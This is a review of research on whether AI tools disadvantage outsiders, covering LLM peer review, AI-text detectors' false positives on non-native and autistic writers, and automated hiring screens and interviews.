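An LLM reviewer could ignore names and style and still disadvantage outsiders if it can't recognise what is good about their work. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) compared GPT-4o's reviews of papers from two 2024 finance meetings with whether the field's top three journals published those papers over the next two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after an adjustment for the authors' reputations. Only the model's judgements of correctness and exposition helped predict publication. The newer GPT-5 also failed to make predictive judgements of originality and significance.

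This is worrying for someone whose main strength is an unusual idea, because the model would mark her down for a clumsy explanation and its assessment of the idea would be very unreliable. Publication isn't a perfect measure of quality, though, since human referees helped decide which papers were published, and they may reward polished exposition too.

Measuring AI reviewers by their agreement with human reviewers has the same drawback. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the original papers were closer to the human average than an individual human reviewer's scores were, but a model can do well on that measure just by avoiding extreme scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model's scores identified the accepted one about 71% of the time. Those acceptance decisions came from the same conference where Lepp and Smith found lower ratings for authors in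 countries where English is less widely spoken.

All of these tests used papers, and the results may not carry over to grant proposals. Funders often want to know whether an applicant can carry out the work, so they have a reason to consider her record and can't always hide who she is. A proposal also describes research that hasn't been done yet, so cautious wording is often the honest choice. The closest evidence is Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's audit of university prestige. Grants were one of its four kinds of decision, but the models scored candidates rather than research plans. A comparable test would take real proposals, such as those UKRI is releasing to researchers, and vary the applicant's university, record and English one at a time.

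## Tests of AI-text detectors on non-native English

LLM reviewers showed no preference between native and fluent second-language prose, but a journal or employer may also run the engineer's text through an AI-text detector. If the detector wrongly flags her text, she can't easily prove that she wrote it herself. A widely reported 2023 experiment found that detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays it tested by non-native writers. The best current detectors make far fewer of these errors, but there is little evidence on whether native and non-native writers face the same risk.

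### How detectors work

Every detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI-written text through. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families by how they calculate the score.

Token-statistics detectors are the simplest kind. They run the text through a language model, which estimates the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The detector then checks how probable the writer's tokens were, or how high they ranked among the model's predictions. LLMs tend to produce likely tokens, so a text made up mostly of them looks machine-made.

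Zero-shot detectors, which aren't trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, also use a language model's probabilities, but many compare those probabilities with a benchmark. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the text is more probable than alternative wordings the model could have produced. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models, which helps it allow for subjects that leave any writer little choice of words.

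Trained classifiers, such as the commercial detector Pangram, learn to tell human and AI texts apart from large collections of both. A classifier can pick up any difference between the two collections, even one that has nothing to do with authorship. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained one on Czech texts and tested it on essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. It correctly recognised 71.6% of the essays as human, but only because many of the files contained an unusual character, the non-breaking space. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the figure fell to 42.4%. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found a similar problem in Russian, where removing emphasis markers from a text, without changing any words, changed the verdict from a confident "machine" to "human".

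### Perplexity and plain prose

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens))

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to every token in a text. Suppose that after "The", a model gives "results" a probability of 0.2, then "were" 0.5 and "good" 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.01, or about 4.6. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely words. If the last word were "bracing" instead, with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be about 46.

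Someone with a limited English vocabulary will tend to choose common words like "good" over rarer ones like "bracing". This makes her prose more predictable, which lowers its perplexity and makes it look more like an LLM's. Grammatical mistakes raise perplexity, because a sequence like "The results was" is unlikely. A detector that relies on perplexity should therefore be most likely to wrongly flag people who write plain, correct English, and a writer's risk could rise as her grammar improves.

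### The 2023 experiment

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

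The two groups differed in more than their first language, since test candidates and 13-year-olds write about different things for different reasons. Liang and colleagues therefore also asked ChatGPT to reword the essays. Making the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's lowered the false positive rate to 11.8%. Simplifying the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, raised the rate from 5.2% to 56.7%.

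"False positives" is a slightly odd term for these results, since ChatGPT had rewritten both sets of essays. But its involvement can't explain why the detectors flagged one set less often and the other more often. Vocabulary is a much better explanation, and perplexity rose in the first set and fell in the second, as the theory predicts. The researchers also had ChatGPT write college application essays and then revise them in more literary language, and the best of the same detectors caught only 13%. An honest test candidate was therefore more likely to be flagged than a cheat who asked ChatGPT for more literary language.

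The perplexity gap also appeared in professional writing. Among 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR in the last round before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' ratings. The difference was only modestly significant, and the researchers didn't report how many of those abstracts the detectors would have flagged.

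Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warned that newer detectors might behave differently. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), a systematic review about medical students, still reports similar figures, with median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. Detectors now on sale would need to be tested before anyone applied those rates to them.

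### A different result in Czech

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech, with 450 essays by people who had studied the language for at least two years and 450 by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays had higher perplexity, typically about 32 compared with 24. When they applied the same method to the English essays from 2023, they reproduced the original result, with perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

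Their explanation is that Czech has many word endings to get wrong, so learners make more grammatical mistakes, and these outweigh the effect of a small vocabulary. In a smaller comparison of advanced learners with older native pupils, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The advanced learners' essays also had lower perplexity than the other learners' essays, which is consistent with better grammar making a text more predictable.

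None of the three kinds of detector tested was consistently harsher on non-native writers. The commercial one, Plagramme, flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the schoolchildren's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two detectors that the researchers trained themselves also showed no consistent bias, but they were poor at recognising human writing outside the genres they were trained on. One wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT.

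The most important result for applicants writing in English came from a side experiment in which Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the 2023 essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. That is a big improvement on 61%, but still a severe bias. Perplexity doesn't seem to be the cause this time, since it had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores. Therefore, a vendor that says its product doesn't use perplexity has not shown that the product is fair.

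### What professional editing does to the scores

Park and colleagues had much more data, from a company that edits academic English. They collected 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly research manuscripts and application essays, each in its original and professionally edited versions. About 105,000 dated from before ChatGPT's release, so any AI flag on those is almost certainly wrong. The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. The table shows eight of the detectors.

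| Detector | Family | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
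| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The extreme figures partly reflect the researchers' choice of threshold. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, although 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for each detector. A Log-rank user could avoid flagging every document by setting a higher threshold. Binoculars' 0.0% may also be less impressive than it looks, because the study included no AI-written texts and so couldn't measure how many Binoculars would miss. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Binoculars and three other free detectors on AI-rewritten abstracts. With thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, all four missed more than two-thirds of the abstracts from every LLM.

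The effect of editing is easier to interpret because the author, topic and threshold stay the same. Editing made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more documents and MAGE flag fewer. (The fall for MAGE is 9 points in one of the paper's tables and 13 in another.) These shifts tended to be larger when the editor changed more. Scores from the token-statistics detectors also rose, probably because correcting mistakes makes text more predictable. If the engineer pays someone to fix her English, her risk of a false flag may rise or fall depending on which detector the journal uses, and she is unlikely to know which one that is.

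The study had no native-speaker group, so it doesn't show that detectors treat non-native writers worse than native speakers. It also left out commercial detectors. One of the three researchers, Jeong, works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents and has an interest in how people view edited prose. However, the results don't simply favor editing, which raised some scores and lowered others.

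### Autistic writers

A detector might also penalise native speakers whose style is unusual. Some autistic people have reported being falsely accused of using AI, which they attribute to their formal or formulaic writing. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. Shorter texts attract more false flags, so the researchers also cut every post to 300 words and found rates of 1.7% and 1.2%.

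The gap is statistically significant but small, and the evidence is indirect. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum, and some posts date from after 2020, so a few may have been AI-written. Perplexity can't explain the gap, since it was slightly higher on average in the autistic group. The researchers tested only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2.

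That detector appears to be a version of the RoBERTa classifier that flagged 93% of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. The two teams may have set it up differently, but the contrast with less than 2% on Reddit suggests that a detector's false positive rate on one kind of writing is a poor guide to its rate on another. Detectors therefore need to be tested on the documents they will screen, such as papers for a journal or cover letters for an employer.

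### Commercial detectors

Commercial detectors do much better than free ones. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and the free RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including 192 from résumés. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the résumé passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged about 0.1%, and RoBERTa flagged 69%. Short texts were harder, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words.

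These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each kind of text using the same passages on which they measured the results. Epoch AI, a research group, used the products' default settings instead. According to The Decoder, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%.

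Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution decide what share of human-written texts it is willing to flag, such as 0.5%, and then adjust the threshold to stay below that cap. Pangram was the only detector in their test that met a 0.5% cap and still caught nearly all the AI text. An overall cap isn't enough to protect outsiders. If a fifth of honest applicants are non-native speakers, a detector could flag 2.5% of them and no native speakers and still average 0.5%. To protect non-native speakers, an institution would need to apply the cap to them separately and check it on texts it knows they wrote themselves.

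*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the best direct comparison for current products. It covers 7,462 applications, each with at least five essays, to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Among people who applied in the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8%, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

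This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the rates are equal. An overall rate of 0.8% means that GPTZero wrongly flagged fewer than 60 people, too few to rule out a modest gap. Applicants to a selective master's programme also probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates, which may help explain why the result differs so much from Plagramme's 23%. The low rates also depend on which verdicts an institution treats as flags. The 0.8% covers only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence. Including "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised the share of essays wrongly flagged about tenfold.

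Text length may also matter. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, claims that its false positive rate differs significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words (cited in Chambers and Kelley). Many cover letters and abstracts are shorter than that.

### Suspicious human readers

If an institution stops using a detector, its readers still guess which texts were written by AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays from the programme, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When an officer thought an essay was probably written by AI, GPTZero had labelled it human about a third of the time. GPTZero's low false positive rate makes it reasonable to treat its labels as correct, so the officers appear to have been much less accurate than the software.

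They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and for whether an AI had written the essay. The admissions office never ran a detector on its applicants' essays. Yet applicants who submitted AI-written essays were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than those who didn't, after the researchers adjusted for nearly 400 characteristics. Something the researchers couldn't measure may explain part of that difference.

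The study doesn't report whether the officers suspected honest international applicants more often than honest Americans. But some of the conference reviewers Lepp and Smith interviewed associated LLM-like words with non-native authors, so readers may not suspect native and non-native writers equally. On present evidence, a good commercial detector with a strict threshold is probably safer for an honest second-language writer than a reader's hunch, though a free detector may be far worse than either.

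### Keeping up with new models

A detector that is accurate today can fail when a new LLM comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published in PNAS before ChatGPT and had 23 LLM versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They trained detectors on rewrites by a company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next one, with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. For 18 of the 20 later versions, the detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of their predecessors.

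An institution that wants to catch text from every model could train one detector per model and flag anything that at least one of them flags. Nakajima and Mizuno tried this with 23 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate. If the detectors' errors were independent, the combined rate would be about 21%. The errors partly overlapped, so the detectors together wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

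Pangram showed a similar tradeoff, flagging only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missing between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. It again did worst on Muse-Glimmer. Two authors who had used AI in the same way could therefore get different verdicts because they chose different chatbots.

Nakajima and Mizuno's results show why a low false positive rate may not last, although they didn't compare native and non-native authors. An editor who learns that the detector misses most text from a popular new model will be tempted to lower the threshold or add a second detector. Either change would put more honest authors at risk of being wrongly flagged, and if the added detector resembles Plagramme, most of them will be second-language writers.

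### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a journal uses the detector from the earlier cover-letter example, which catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of texts written by native speakers and 6% of those written by non-native speakers. Of the journal's 1,000 submissions, 200 are written by AI, 400 by native speakers and 400 by non-native speakers.

| | Number of papers | Share flagged | Papers flagged |
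| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Human-written, native author | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Human-written, non-native author | 400 | 6% | 24 |

The journal wrongly flags 28 people, 24 of them non-native speakers, and about 13% of all its flags are wrong. If each group submitted half of the AI-written papers, 4% of the flags on native speakers and 21% of the flags on non-native speakers would be wrong. An editor who treats every flag as equally strong evidence will therefore be unfair to non-native speakers, even if she never looks at an author's name.

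A flag is less likely to be correct when fewer papers are AI-written. If only 20 of the 1,000 submissions were AI-written and everything else stayed the same, the detector would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 34 honest authors. Roughly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

The 1% and 6% are invented, and the result depends heavily on which detector the journal uses. With Plagramme's rates on the 2023 essays, the journal would wrongly flag about 92 of the 800 honest authors, all of them non-native. With Pangram's rate on the PNAS abstracts, it would probably flag nobody. The difference matters if a flag alone can end an application, and NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has already used Pangram to desk-reject submissions.

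### Correct flags for permitted help

A detector can also harm second-language writers when its result is correct. Suppose an engineer writes a paper in her own words and asks an LLM to improve the English, as the journal's rules allow. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human-written text that an AI has rewritten, so a flag on her paper would be correct. If the editor then rejects the paper for being AI-written, he treats her unfairly because he has misread what the flag means.

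This problem probably affects second-language writers most, because they have the most to gain from language help. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of the international applicants in Isley and colleagues' study and 38.6% of the domestic ones. The programme prohibited AI, so those applicants had broken its rules, but the gap gives some idea of who would be flagged where AI is allowed. The difference may be smaller in science. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) estimated only slightly more LLM use in biology preprints from China and continental Europe than in those from North America and Britain.

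In the journal example, suppose that non-native speakers submitted 130 of the 200 AI-written papers, and that 60 of these authors had used an LLM only to rewrite their own prose, as the rules allowed. The detector would flag 54 of the 60, more than twice the number of non-native authors it falsely identifies as using AI. A detector that made no errors would flag all 60.

Detection methods may miss lighter help from an LLM. Liang had an LLM proofread some abstracts and restructure others, then applied a method that estimates how much of a collection an LLM has written. Proofreading raised the estimate by only about one percentage point, whereas restructuring raised it to around 50%. Detectors that classify single documents may behave differently. Pangram has a separate label for AI-assisted text, which could help an editor tell proofreading from restructuring, but no label can show whether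 the ideas were the author's own.

A journal could avoid the problem by banning all AI help, since every correct flag would then identify a broken rule, but second-language writers would lose a tool that helps them catch up. In the essays Isley and colleagues studied, grammar, style and clarity improved after ChatGPT's release, and by 2025 the improvement was about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones.

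## What records from real hiring systems show

In most of the tests so far, researchers gave screening tools documents they had written, chosen or altered. Records from working systems cover real applicants, who differ in many ways, so it is harder to tell why one passed and another failed. But these records can show things a résumé test can't, such as whether employers all reject the same people and how well the people a tool picks do the job.

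The largest collection comes from pymetrics, the vendor of assessment games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its results for 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto it. The researchers treat a "do not recommend" result as a rejection, since few employers can read thousands of applications by hand. However, they did not see the employers' final decisions, and they cite research on smaller pools in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants ranked in the bottom half.

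### Racial gaps that pooled figures hide

Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants' applications and 52.5% of Black applicants'. That is an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a similar finding. But US guidelines apply the rule job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested.

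| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |

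The 10.62% is therefore a share of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not of all 1,746. Without the correction for multiple tests, the share would be 17.6%.

Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose a vendor screens for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each attracts 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. Its software recommends 700 Black and 600 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 400 Black and 600 white applicants for the finance job. The pooled rates are 55% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.92, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.67. The extra recommendations for warehouse work do not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

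Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. If one group applied mostly to very selective jobs, its pooled rate would be low even if all groups had the same rate within each job. Either way, the pooled ratio is weak evidence about any particular job, but official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to allow vendors to report it.

Stanford HAI's summary of the research says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact on their group. In the paper, those figures are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are 30.70% and 18.53%. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed.

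pymetrics tries to remove racial gaps from each model it builds. One possible reason for the remaining gaps is that the people who eventually applied differed from those in the data the vendor used to check its models. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that their count is too low because they had to leave out positions with too little data. They also can't say whether the employers' recruiters would have done better. The closest comparison is the large correspondence audit by Kline, Rose and Walters, which found that 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. But that audit sent out equally strong résumés, so the two percentages measure different things.

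This evidence is about race and games. The models did not use résumés, degrees or cover letters, and no LLM was involved. The published results don't show whether a self-taught engineer would do better or worse at the games than a graduate. The findings on systemic rejection are more relevant to outsiders, because they cover individuals' outcomes across employers, whatever group those individuals belong to.

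### Rejection from every position

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers first calculated, as a baseline, the average applicant's chance of failing everywhere if each position kept its actual rejection rate but decided independently of the others.

The observed rate was higher than this baseline regardless of how many positions people applied to. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation. Independent decisions would have produced about 3% if every position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with less than 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The second result rests on few people, since only 522 applied to exactly ten positions and 4% of them is about 20. About 84% of applicants applied to just one position.

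In a few cases, the cause was that two employers used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies with the same model. A more common cause is probably the reuse of game results. Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics uses the stored results for any other position they apply to in that time. Someone who plays badly because of a fever will be judged on that performance in every pymetrics application for most of a year, even if each employer has its own model.

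Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether people could avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its other models, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. No one was rejected by every model, and the least successful person got 52 recommendations, or about 11%.

Because applying for all 495 jobs is unrealistic, the researchers then limited each person to the models that had actually assessed them and any others that shared an applicant with those. When the researchers drew positions at random from this set, which averaged 145 models, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

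### Whether the shared vendor is to blame

The paper attributes the excess to employers' shared dependence on one vendor. Its main support is a comparison with the audit by Kline, Rose and Walters, which covered 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Those companies presumably used a mixture of recruiters and software from different vendors. Bommasani and colleagues grouped résumés that shared a name and other key characteristics, and treated each group as one applicant. The rate of systemic rejection was about what independent decisions would produce, and the differences overall were no larger than chance would explain. Among applicants with four applications, for example, 28.9% got no callback, compared with an expected 33.3%.

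This comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ways that last from one application to the next, which produces overlapping rejections even when employers decide separately. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at each job, while the other half face a 64% chance. The average is 42%, almost the same as in the pymetrics data. If every employer decides alone, about 8.5% of people who apply to four jobs will be rejected from all four, close to the 10% in the data. Getting that risk below 0.1% would take 14 applications, compared with 8 if every applicant faced the same 42% chance.

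Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which removed these differences. Their data would therefore look close to independent whoever did the screening, so the data can't show how often separate recruiters would reject the same real person.

Another problem with the records of repeat applicants is that people usually stop applying once they get a job, so those with ten applications are likely to include an unusual number who had already failed several times. The simulation avoids this problem by drawing positions at random, which makes it better evidence that rejections overlap. It still can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from lasting differences between applicants.

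A better comparison would follow the same real people through positions that use one vendor and positions that don't. To show whether the rejections were mistaken, it would also need some measure of how well those people could do the work. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the pymetrics data lack such a measure.

### A résumé screener that favoured outsiders

The best evidence in favour of screening tools comes from a live experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a model that the company had trained on four years of past applications to predict who would get a job offer. The model used education, work history, listed skills and how often particular words appeared, but no names or demographic data. The training data counted everyone whom recruiters hadn't interviewed as a failure, so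 in theory the model was likely to reproduce the recruiters' prejudices.

The model scored about 40,000 new applications and picked out roughly 800 people with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. The company guaranteed an interview to a randomly chosen half of them and put the other half through the usual human screening. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

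Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the software's picks anyway and rejected the rest, most often for lack of qualifications. Of those they would have rejected, 37% passed the interviews and got an offer, and they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants chosen by both the recruiters and the software. About 87% of those offered a job accepted. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the code they added and deleted each day. Interviewers also rated the software's picks higher for leadership and cultural fit, though not for general aptitude.

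According to Cowgill, the gains came mainly from non-traditional candidates, such as those from less prestigious colleges, those with no referral or previous experience, and those with atypical credentials. Women and racial minorities also benefited, but the results for non-traditional candidates are the direct evidence about outsiders.

Cowgill's explanation for why the model didn't just copy the recruiters is that they were inconsistent. When they made occasional exceptions to their usual choices, the results gave the model the information it needed to correct those choices. Suppose recruiters interview 60% of applicants from famous colleges and 30% of the rest, and that 20% of those interviewed from famous colleges pass, compared with 50% of the others interviewed. Offers then go to 12% of applicants from famous colleges and 15% of the rest, so a model trained to predict offers will rank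 the rest higher. If the recruiters had interviewed only 10% of the second group, its offer rate would be 5%, and the model would rank applicants from famous colleges higher.

For the same reason, inspecting a model's weights can give the wrong idea of whom it helps. A tool that marks down inexperienced applicants may still select more of them for interviews than recruiters did, if the recruiters marked them down even more.

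The software in Cowgill's experiment could add interviews but never took one away, so the results show the value of giving applicants a second route to an interview, not what would happen if an employer let the software reject people. That may partly explain why his results look better for minorities than those of Li and colleagues, whose conventional model replaced the recruiters' choices and selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The figures also imply only about 120 extra interviews and 40 extra hires, so the productivity estimate depends on a few dozen people. In the 2020 draft, the section on how results differed between groups has a heading but no text, which makes the claim about non-traditional candidates hard to assess.

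The results include almost no evidence about language. The model counted words such as "served" and "directed", so an applicant's vocabulary could affect her score, but Cowgill doesn't include second-language speakers among the groups he reports as benefiting.

### Filters that never make exceptions

A model like Cowgill's could help the engineer, who has no degree, only if recruiters have interviewed people like her. If a filter rejects everyone without a degree, the model has no interviews with such candidates to learn from.

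Fuller and colleagues documented how common such filters were in 2020, before employers had LLMs to read applications. They surveyed more than 2,250 executives and 8,000 overlooked workers in the US, the UK and Germany. For jobs that need some training but no degree, 94% of employers said their process screened out qualified people who didn't match the exact criteria, a higher share than for high-skilled jobs.

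The survey also offers some evidence that the rejected workers could do the job. Companies that deliberately hired from overlooked groups said these employees outperformed their colleagues on six measures, including productivity, attendance and quality of work. They also reported being 36% less likely to face a skills shortage. These are executives' impressions, and the people they hired may have been the best of those groups, so the result doesn't show that the average person rejected by a filter would do as well.

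Fuller and colleagues recommend replacing negative filters, such as those for career gaps, with searches for the skills a job needs. An employer unwilling to replace a filter could waive it for a small random sample of applicants and see how they do in interviews. This would require some interviews, but it would provide exceptions like those Cowgill's model learned from.

### AI interviewers in the Philippines

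Software can also help outsiders by giving more people the chance to speak. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned about 60% of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 20% to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 20% choose.

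The AI asked questions and follow-ups from the same guide as the recruiters, and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It took no part in the hiring decision, which a human recruiter made after reviewing each applicant's interview and written test results.

| Share of all applicants assigned to each interviewer | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
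| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group did better at every stage, although most of the firm's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be of lower quality. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired this way were no less productive. One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for recruiters. Recruiters were also much more likely to end an interview early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, though the authors say the firm had no part in the analysis.

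The experiment therefore supports the argument that automated interviews can find good workers whom a hurried recruiter would miss. It doesn't show that software should make the decision, and it provides little evidence about applicants with unusual credentials, because the firm interviews almost everyone who applies for these entry-level jobs.

Every job required fluent English, and the written test assessed reading, vocabulary and grammar on a six-level scale. Applicants interviewed by the AI scored slightly lower on the test (3.15) than those interviewed by people (3.24). Because the firm had assigned interviewers at random, one explanation is that recruiters ended interviews with weaker English speakers early more often than the AI did, so fewer of those applicants took the test.

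AI interviews also led recruiters to give the language test more weight and the interview less. Among people who applied in person, a language score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.8 percentage points after a human interview and by 13.6 points after an AI one. The effect of the interview score fell from 9.1 points to 4.4. Recruiters apparently put less trust in a conversation they had only listened to. This would help applicants who write English well but get nervous speaking it, and hurt fluent speakers who make mistakes in writing.

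When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Those who did had lower English scores than those who picked a person (3.14 vs. 3.37). They may have felt more comfortable speaking imperfect English to a machine, but the AI could also interview them immediately, so convenience is at least as good an explanation.

### Accents

In an automated interview, speech recognition software may mishear an applicant because of her accent, and the person or software scoring the interview may mark her down for how she sounds. Jabarian and Henkel list accents among the difficulties a voice agent has to handle, but they designed their experiment to compare interviewers, not accents. Their applicants came from one country, where they say the usual accent is close to an American one. The system's success with these applicants is weak evidence that it would understand a mixture of Nigerian,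 Vietnamese and Scottish speakers.

The voice agent had technical problems in 7% of the AI interviews. It would be useful to know whether these were more common among people with strong accents, since a failed call can end an application before anyone has judged it. When calls were completed, applicants in the Philippines had some protection against being misheard because recruiters could listen to the recording. An employer that gives the transcript to an LLM instead removes that protection, so a misheard answer may look like a bad one.

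Two LLMs gave Indian interviewees lower scores than British ones, as described earlier, but this doesn't show whether accents affect scores either, because the models read transcripts and couldn't hear anyone's voice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that automated interviews can reward a communication style unrelated to job performance, but it doesn't measure the effect. To do so, researchers could have people with different accents record identical answers, then compare the transcripts, the software's scores and the scores of human listeners. If the transcripts were accurate but the software's scores still differed, the problem would be in the scoring.

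### Recorded interviews scored by software

In many automated interviews, the applicant sees a question on a screen and records an answer, which a person or a program scores later. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested this format with 3,296 applications for technology jobs in the US. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded audio or video interview, a live online interview with a person, or no interview. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then independently scored 1,019 of the completed interviews.

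The AI gave higher scores than the recruiters to women and to racial minorities underrepresented in technology, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants. In shortlists based on its scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of those minorities was over 7 points higher. Its scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work a year later and how senior they were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected their scores for all the later ones.

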